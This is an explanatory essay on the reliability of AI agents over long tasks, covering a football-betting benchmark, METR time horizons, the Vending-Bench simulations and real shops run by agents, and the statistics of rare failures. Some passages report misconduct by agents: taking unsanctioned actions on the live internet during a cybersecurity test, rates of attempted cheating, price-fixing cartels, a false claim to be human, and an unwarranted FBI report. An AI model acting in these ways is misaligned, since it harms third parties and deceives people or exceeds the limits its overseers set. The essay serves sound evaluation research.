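The quantity $D(p^*\|q)$ measures the market's error and $D(p^*\|p)$ the bettor's. Each is zero if the estimate is exactly right and positive otherwise. The bettor's wealth grows only if their error is smaller than the market's.

The bettor therefore doesn't need to forecast football well in absolute terms, but a forecast that is good by other standards can still lose money. On the bets they placed, the models' log loss exceeded the market's by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. The models with larger gaps also lost more money on average. The gaps may be smaller across all matches, because the models usually disagreed with the odds on the matches they chose to bet on.

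Kelly staking can't turn a worse forecast into a profit. For a single bet that wins $r$ pounds per pound staked, the Kelly stake is

$$f^* = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r},$$

where $p$ is again the bettor's own estimate. If the estimate is too high, the formula gives the best stake for a bet that isn't on offer. When the true chance gives the bettor no advantage, every stake above zero lowers the growth rate, and a smaller one only lowers it less.

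Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a home win and the bettor thinks the home team has a 60% chance of winning. The full Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll. The table shows the growth rate per bet for that stake and for smaller ones.

| True chance of winning | Full Kelly (20%) | Half Kelly (10%) | Quarter Kelly (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.0% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| 55% | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.4% |
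| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% | −0.1% |

If the true chance is 55%, the bettor has a real advantage but has estimated it at twice its true size. Full Kelly stakes then produce no long-run growth, and half stakes are exactly right. If the bettor was right about the 60%, half stakes still give about three-quarters of the best growth rate. Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet profitably on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason.

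The bets on Burnley show the same protection in a single match. Opus used quarter Kelly stakes. Full Kelly stakes, calculated separately for the three bets, would have lost about half of the bankroll on the opening day. Even so, quarter stakes are poor protection against a probability estimate of 40% when the market implies 12.5%.

Benter also mixed his own probabilities with the market's. If Opus had weighted its own estimate at 10% and the market's at 90%, it would have put Burnley's chance at about 15%, and the quarter Kelly stake on a Burnley win would have been under £2 instead of £17. Later in the same run, after its opening loss, Opus similarly diagnosed the fault in its forecasting program and rebuilt the program to stay closer to the bookmaker's odds. Its bankroll had fallen to £135 at one point but was back to almost £220 by the end of the season.

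In Gemini's profitable run, the program mistakenly calculated every stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the current bankroll, so gains and losses added up rather than compounding. Staking this way can bankrupt a bettor after enough losses, but the stakes in this run were about 5%, and it finished with a gain of 33.7%.

### Promoted teams and a high-scoring season

Three teams leave the Premier League every summer and three others replace them. In 2023 the replacements were Burnley, Sheffield United and Luton. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the models had no records of it playing in the Premier League. Burnley and Sheffield United had played there recently, but with different squads.

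In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for handling promoted teams. In one GLM-5 run, the agent noticed on the first day that its apparent advantage in Luton's match came from missing data. It added a rule to skip Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United. In a Kimi run, the agent judged teams by their records since 1993 and so expected a 233% profit from a bet on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league. In some Opus runs, the agent recognised that a forecast for a promoted team was implausible but followed it anyway, reasoning that it should stick to its forecasting model. This may be partly because the benchmark's instructions threatened to ban agents that bet on intuition.

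The promoted teams are a case of distribution shift for a forecasting program fitted to earlier seasons, since the mismatch exists from the first matchday. They are also part of the league's longer-run non-stationarity, because its membership changes every year. A backtest can cover this kind of change if it checks how the strategy would have done with each earlier season's promoted teams.

A change in how the whole league plays is harder to prepare for. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67. Draws are less common when teams score more, and there were 82 instead of the usual 97 or so. In one run, GLM-5 assumed that 25% of matches would be draws, which was about right for past seasons, but the rate this season was 21.6%. At odds of 4.0, a bettor who backed draws all season would break even if 25% of matches were draws, but would lose about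 14% of the money staked at a rate of 21.6%.

A model could hardly have learned this from draws alone. Even if the true draw rate had stayed the same, about one season in 20 would have 82 draws or fewer by chance, and halfway through the season the evidence would have been weaker still. The change in goals was much clearer, and 100 matches would have been enough to detect it if teams had scored at the season's average rate from the start. An agent with only one season has to use signals that reveal a change quickly, and GLM-5 had access to the scores. It wrote three documents criticising its own forecasts, including the fixed draw rate, but never corrected them.

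### Did adapting help?

Grady and colleagues sorted the runs by how much they adapted during the season. Adapting could mean refitting the forecasting program to new results or changing the strategy after losses. The mean return was −11.1% for runs that adapted fully, −49.6% for those that adapted partly, and −70.0% for those that did not adapt.

These figures fit the idea that a fixed strategy becomes less effective over time, but they don't show how much adapting helped. The stronger models adapted more often, but they also made better forecasts and fewer programming errors. Runs that went bankrupt early had fewer chances to adapt. One way to adapt was to bet almost nothing, as the GPT-5.4 run with the penny bets did. That keeps the return close to zero, far better than in most runs, without improving the forecasts.

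Comparing runs of the same model removes some of these differences, and the results are mixed. The only Gemini run that refitted its program gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But the best Opus run did not adapt during the season. The GPT-5.4 run with the most elaborate method tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most so far. It lost 32.9%, the worst result for that model. Switching this way can mean reacting to luck, because a few wins at long odds can put a bad rule ahead.

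Grady and colleagues also asked experts from betting funds to help write a 52-point scale for judging strategies. It covers areas such as stake sizes, promoted teams and correction for lucky backtests. Among the models, Opus had the highest average score, 26.5%, while the experienced human's strategy scored 73.1%. About 8% of runs scoring 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with 55% of runs scoring 5 or less. Part of this relationship is built in, because the scale gives points for careful staking.

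In a more direct test, Opus received the scale before the season. Over three runs, its average score rose to 55% and its mean return to −0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers instead did not improve its score or its returns. Three runs are too few to measure the gain, but they suggest some of the losses came from Opus failing to choose or carry out known methods, rather than from a lack of data.

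### How much one season can show

All 25 runs bet on the same season, so a surprising result could help or hurt many of them at once. GPT-5.4's best run bet £8.64 on one such result, in a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, at odds of 10.0 and received £86.40. The net gain of £77.76 was slightly more than the run's profit for the whole season. More runs of the same season would show how the model's choices vary, but not how it would do in a season without that upset.

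The averages are also imprecise. The standard error of Opus's mean, calculated from its five returns, is about 11 points, as large as its mean loss, so the results don't rule out that it breaks even on average. To estimate the spread of Opus's returns, Grady and colleagues simulated 50,000 seasons, each time picking one of its five runs and drawing matchday returns from it at random. About 33% of these seasons made a profit. This estimate is more useful than the mean to someone planning a single run, but it assumes that the next season will be made up of the same matchdays. One season with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about \$2,000, which limits the number of real runs.

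The bookmaker's margin also made it hard to profit. Grady and colleagues used odds with an average margin of 5.3%, so someone betting without any knowledge would lose about 5% of each stake on average. If that person placed 115 bets, the average number for GPT-5.4, and staked 5% of the bankroll on each, the expected loss would be about 25% of the starting bankroll. A small loss therefore doesn't show that a model forecasts worse than chance. The models' data also lacked some information that other bettors may have had just before kick-off, such as news of a late injury.

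The compulsory bets matter much less. A model that bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would lose at most £1.20, or 0.5% of its bankroll, and so beat the average of all five models. The Kelly stake for a bettor with no advantage is zero, and penny bets are very close to that. The models could protect their money, but most did not recognise that they should.

Jacobs reports in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* that the models did consistently worse than humans, but the evidence for this is thin. The experienced human gained 5.1%, but on only 39 bets, and that person's own model implied a 38% chance of losing money on them. A second person, an AI researcher with no betting experience, lost 4.3%. Both people did better than any model's average, but three individual model runs made more money than either person. The Dixon–Coles model, a standard statistical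 method from the 1990s, lost 15.4%. Grady and colleagues state at one point that it beat every language model, but by their own figures it did worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus.

The models may also have remembered the season's results, since their training data extended past its end. GPT-5.4 correctly recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to City. The models were instructed to follow a rule-based strategy instead of their memory, and Grady and colleagues found no sign that any of them cheated. Any that did use remembered results would probably have done worse without them. A benchmark that ran on live matches would rule this out, and General Reasoning plans one for when models start to do well.

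### Agents smaller than their world

Research on continual learning gives a reason to expect that a strategy fitted once will keep falling behind. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy and must use approximations, according to a description of an earlier talk by Javed from Amii (2023), a Canadian research institute.

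In a later version of their paper, written with David Szepesvari and Martha White, Bowling and Elelimy point out that even a world with fixed rules will then appear to change unpredictably. For example, if a betting program records only scores, an injury to a team's goalkeeper will show up as an unexplained drop in the team's results. A program that also had the team sheets could account for the drop. More data about past scores won't solve this, but giving recent matches more weight may help.

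*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from limits on computation. In much of machine learning theory, an agent's shortfall per step goes to zero as it gathers information. If the agent can use only a limited amount of information, the shortfall typically persists, and continuing to adapt can help even in a stationary environment. The agent also has to choose between keeping old knowledge and making room for new knowledge. A football forecaster faces this choice when deciding how quickly to discount last season's results.

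*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticises artificial benchmarks for shifts that are unlike those in practice. KellyBench avoids this weakness by using shifts that really happened, such as promotions and changes in scoring. It is still weak evidence for the big world hypothesis, because many runs failed for simpler reasons, such as code that the model never ran. The hypothesis also does not imply that an agent must lose money, because other bettors are smaller than the world too. Under the growth formula, an agent only has to be less wrong than they are to grow its money.

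Bowling and Elelimy's argument also bears on how to score a single season. They warn that without resets, a high average reward may only show that an agent was lucky enough to end up in a good part of its environment. Their own measure of what an agent would have gained by acting differently is called deviation regret:

$$\rho = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, \text{changed},\,h_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, \text{unchanged},\,h_t\Big]\right).$$

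Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $H$ is how far ahead the comparison looks. In KellyBench, the change might be to divide every stake by four or to bet only pennies. Such comparisons are usually hard because different actions would have led to different events. But a bet in KellyBench doesn't affect any match, so one can calculate what smaller stakes would have earned from any matchday onward using the recorded odds and results.

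This would separate poor decisions from the effect of earlier luck on the bankroll. But it would leave out much of the harm of going bankrupt. A model with no money left can't earn anything with any strategy, so its regret is zero on every remaining matchday. A model that went bankrupt in September could therefore have a lower average regret than one that made small mistakes until May.

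## Language-model agents on long tasks: from success rates to one continuous run

KellyBench follows each model through a whole season, but most tests of language-model agents consist of many separate tasks, and their main result is the share of attempts that succeed. Someone who wants an agent to do the same job correctly every day needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly, which the average success rate doesn't measure.

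### Eight successes in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. That average can come about in several ways.

| Success on individual tasks | Average success rate | Chance of eight successes in a row on one task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

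The last column is the average of $p^8$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task. For a given average success rate, it is lowest when every task has the same $p$. If the agent instead attempts eight separate tasks, each picked at random, it completes all eight 43% of the time in every row. The average success rate is therefore enough for an operator whose jobs vary in this way, but not for one whose agent repeats a single job.

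Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for the second operator. Their benchmark puts an agent in customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

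$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail tasks as 115 requests such as cancellations, returns and exchanges.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Pass@8 is relevant if someone can check eight answers and keep the best, while pass^8 is the relevant measure for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

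### Consistency in newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. One was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the others contained errors. The other was GAIA, 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Over those two years, the models became much more accurate, but their reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

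Their reliability score combines consistency between attempts, resistance to rephrased instructions and technical faults, and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. For consistency of outcomes they use

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, although its pass^8 rises from zero to 0.4%. Some of the low consistency in recent models may simply mean that they have started to solve tasks that older models always failed.

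Other results in the same study are harder to explain this way. Many models still did worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although the newest ones showed modest improvements. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each attempt but in a different order, which makes it harder to check their work against a fixed procedure. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than earlier models' did. On GAIA, however, confidence did not become noticeably better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, which an operator would need to decide when to step in.

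### METR's time horizon

τ-bench compares tasks of broadly similar length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method:

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable times exist, experts estimate them.
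2. The agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at each task length $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is far below the 50% horizon when the slope is shallow.

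A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

An agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If someone picked one of these tasks at random and ran GPT-5 on it eight times, the chance that all eight attempts would succeed is at least about 30%, compared with 0.4% if every attempt were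 a coin toss. GPT-5 is typical in this respect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data had only successes or only failures, while a statistical model with independent attempts predicted about 60%.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then falls by half with every additional $h$ minutes:

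$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with time until failure, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment. The hazard would be constant if a long task consisted of many small steps, each with an independent chance of making the whole task fail. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

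The model also predicts every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, for example, should be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,h \approx 0.322\,h,$$

and the 99% horizon about $h/70$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the measured one was 15. Ord thought that was close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons across models, so the prediction of about a third tended to be too high.

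The constant-hazard model failed badly for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original task suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, that implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes. The table compares the constant-hazard model with the METR curve that passes through both measured horizons.

| Task length for a person | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve |
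|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Ord's model, given only the 50% horizon, predicts about one failure in eight on one-hour tasks, while METR's curve predicts more than one in four.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard can rise or fall:

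$$p(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$ and falls during a task if $k<1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Ord found these estimates persuasive and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With $k=0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which accounts for most of the gap. Ord was still puzzled that the estimated $k$ for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other agents, since a lower value would have explained the rest.

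But the same pattern can appear even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is then about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. If every task had the same hazard, a 50% horizon of 3 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The harder tasks account for most failures at short lengths but almost none of the successes at long lengths. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

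Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot rule it out, however precisely METR measures them. He shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help settle the question. If the hazard is constant within every task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. Likewise, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the four-success horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6 within tasks, which would mean a rising hazard.

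Zhao is cautious about that conclusion. None of his main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard for any model. They pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data, but in the newer data this result disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The test also assumes that repeated attempts are independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed, and that a long task is like a short one continued. The second assumption can't be checked with METR's data, which do not include the same task at several lengths. A rising $k$ could simply mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

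### How much of the gap comes from the curve

METR's method may account for part of the 27-minute figure. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

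Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, which nearly closes the gap with the constant-hazard prediction of 60 minutes. The two extremes need not occur in the same curve or for this model, so this is the most that the choice of curve is likely to explain. METR also found a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow until March 2026, which widened the gap in the original figures.

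Errors in the task lengths work in the same direction. METR thinks that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that this noise tends to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, so a small change in the estimated success rate could move it a long way.

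There was also little data. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks lasting 1 to 4 hours in the original suite. In a note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), a co-author of the original paper said they had no idea whether the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The gap is therefore good evidence against using the constant-hazard formula to predict 80% horizons, but we can't infer much from it about what happens inside a task.

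### The latest horizons

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. It dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, so a few tasks that the model happens to be good at may be enough to move the estimate by hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. According to METR (2026), which introduced the current suite in January, only 5 of the suite's 31 longest tasks have times from people who did them.

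METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving on work that a computer can check but lagged on work that needs judgement. When the models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

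None of these figures gives the length of task that an agent completes 99 times out of 100. METR does not report it because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under Hamilton's. An operator who needs 99% reliability can't work out from the published horizons which tasks are short enough, and has to test the agent on the job itself.

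### One simulated shop

Every task in METR's suite starts afresh, so a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a test in which mistakes carry over. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with \$500 and paying a fee of \$2 a day, and its score is its net worth at the end. It orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. Each of these jobs is simple, so an agent that fails over months of simulated time probably has the skill to do each one.

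Each model ran the shop five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, about \$2,218, but its worst run finished with \$476 and no sales. The other four runs therefore averaged about \$2,650. All the models had some runs that went wrong, and most of those runs never recovered.

The first error was often small, such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery date. In one Sonnet run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and so could not fill the machine. It then tried to close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Waiting for the delivery would have cost only a few dollars. In Ord's constant-hazard model, one failed step ruins the whole task, but this run failed because of how the agent responded to an error it could have recovered from.

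Running out of memory does not seem to have been the main cause of the breakdowns. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run reached this limit and when it broke down.

Vending-Bench 2, released later in 2025, extends the run to a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries may be late, and the headline score is the average of five runs. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about \$5,500 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about \$8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make roughly \$63,000, so even agents that keep the shop going for a year earn far less than they could.

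Results have not improved with every release. Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at one point, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected and formed price-fixing cartels with its competitors in most runs. Such conduct can also raise the balance, so a higher balance doesn't prove that the shop was run better.

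Researchers have since built similar tests based on supermarkets and online stores. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents operate vending machines at several sites, lists seven earlier tests. It notes that it is hard to tell from the final balance why an agent succeeded, so it also scores how the agent handles each site and how its performance changes over time.

### Real shops

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same job with real goods. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop's net worth fell from about \$1,000 to just under \$800. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and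 that it claimed for a time to be a human in a blue blazer.

In the second phase, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. At one point the business had reached \$2,649 of its \$15,000 quarterly target, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*. The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors.

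Between the two phases, Anthropic changed the model and also gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, a better view of its stock and costs, and a second agent as its chief executive. The better results came from the whole set-up, so they do not show what Sonnet 4.5 would have earned with the tools of the first phase.

| Shop | Model | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost about \$200 in a month |
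| Anthropic's shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few weeks at a loss |
| *Wall Street Journal* office | Claude | Gave its stock away; stopped after three weeks |
| Café in Stockholm | Gemini, later GPT | Lost \$6,000 under Gemini |

The *Wall Street Journal* kiosk came from the same project. Wilkins's *King Claudius* describes how journalists there persuaded the agent to offer everything for free, and how the newspaper ended the trial after three weeks. The simulated customers in Vending-Bench do not persistently try to trick the agent, so serving curious journalists was a distribution shift that a good simulated average would not have revealed.

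The café is a more recent case. ZenML reports that Gemini lost \$6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Distill Intelligence credits Mona, one of Andon Labs's retail agents, with sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, but that figure doesn't account for costs, and Mona also lost money on an event.

Each of these shops is a single run with its own location, customers and helpers. Nobody can restart the Stockholm café with the same customers to see whether Gemini was unlucky. Andon Labs now copies the state of a real business into a simulation and runs it forward, so that it can repeat a decision many times. This comes closer to measuring how often things would go wrong from the shop's present position, which is what an owner wants to know. The simulated customers may again be too easy, though.

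### Have higher averages brought steadier runs?

On a fixed job, a better average probably does predict a better single run. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled about every 204 days and the 50% horizon about every 207 days. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled twice and METR's curve for it kept the same shape, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 71% to 85%. The second phase of Project Vend fits this pattern. So does KellyBench, where the two models with the best average returns were also the only ones that never lost everything.

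The same numbers imply no gain in reliability for someone who gives each new agent a longer job. When both horizons grow at the same pace, success on a task at the 50% horizon is as uncertain as before, and the 80% horizon stays the same fraction of the 50% one. That fraction was about a tenth for Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, the 80% horizon would take nearly 14 months to reach today's 50% horizon.

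Data from work inside companies, like the GAIA results, is evidence against a general gain in steadiness. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's trend and the forecasts built on it with data OpenAI published about its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Real tasks are messier than METR's, and staff may hand over harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

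## Rare failures in large numbers of runs

Even a very steady agent will eventually fail if its operator runs it often enough. If each run fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Failure rate per run | At least one in 50 runs | At least one in 1,000 runs | At least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
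| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 1%, an operator needs a failure rate of about one in a million, which ordinary testing can hardly confirm. If an agent completes $n$ test runs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate $p$ is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly $3/n$. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its current flagship model, OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

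### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. At that rate, the probability of at least one such run in 50 independent runs is about 98.6%. Given sampling error, the true rate in the test could plausibly have been as low as 4.5%, but even then the probability would be about 90%.

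The test conditions matter much more. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. The public cannot get the models in this configuration, and AISI says it does not know how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so the 8.2% is not an estimate of how often these models would do this in ordinary use.

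It doesn't describe any one of the models either. Nine of the ten runs were of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The remaining run, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for the other 2.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of at least one in 50 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 77% |
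| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | anywhere from 0% to 97% |

The last row has a wide range because 44 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is also uncertain, since one failure in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 15%.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The same institute has measured attempted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, which it defines as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. According to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. At those rates, the chance of at least one attempt in ten independent runs is 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56% for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of these attempts may not have affected anyone outside the test.

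### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

The limit of $3/n$ applies when each test run counts only as a pass or a failure. Testers can learn more if they also measure how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this for single queries to a language model in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. The paper calls the share of answers that show some unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a test that tries it once.

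Their method estimates how bad the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test:

1. Draw $m$ test queries from the same mix that users will send, and measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises as $p_i$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative because high scores are rarer.
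4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, extend the line to the share $1/n$. The score there is $\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and converting it back gives a forecast elicitation probability of $e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$ for the worst query.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one, called the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, but it remains an assumption.

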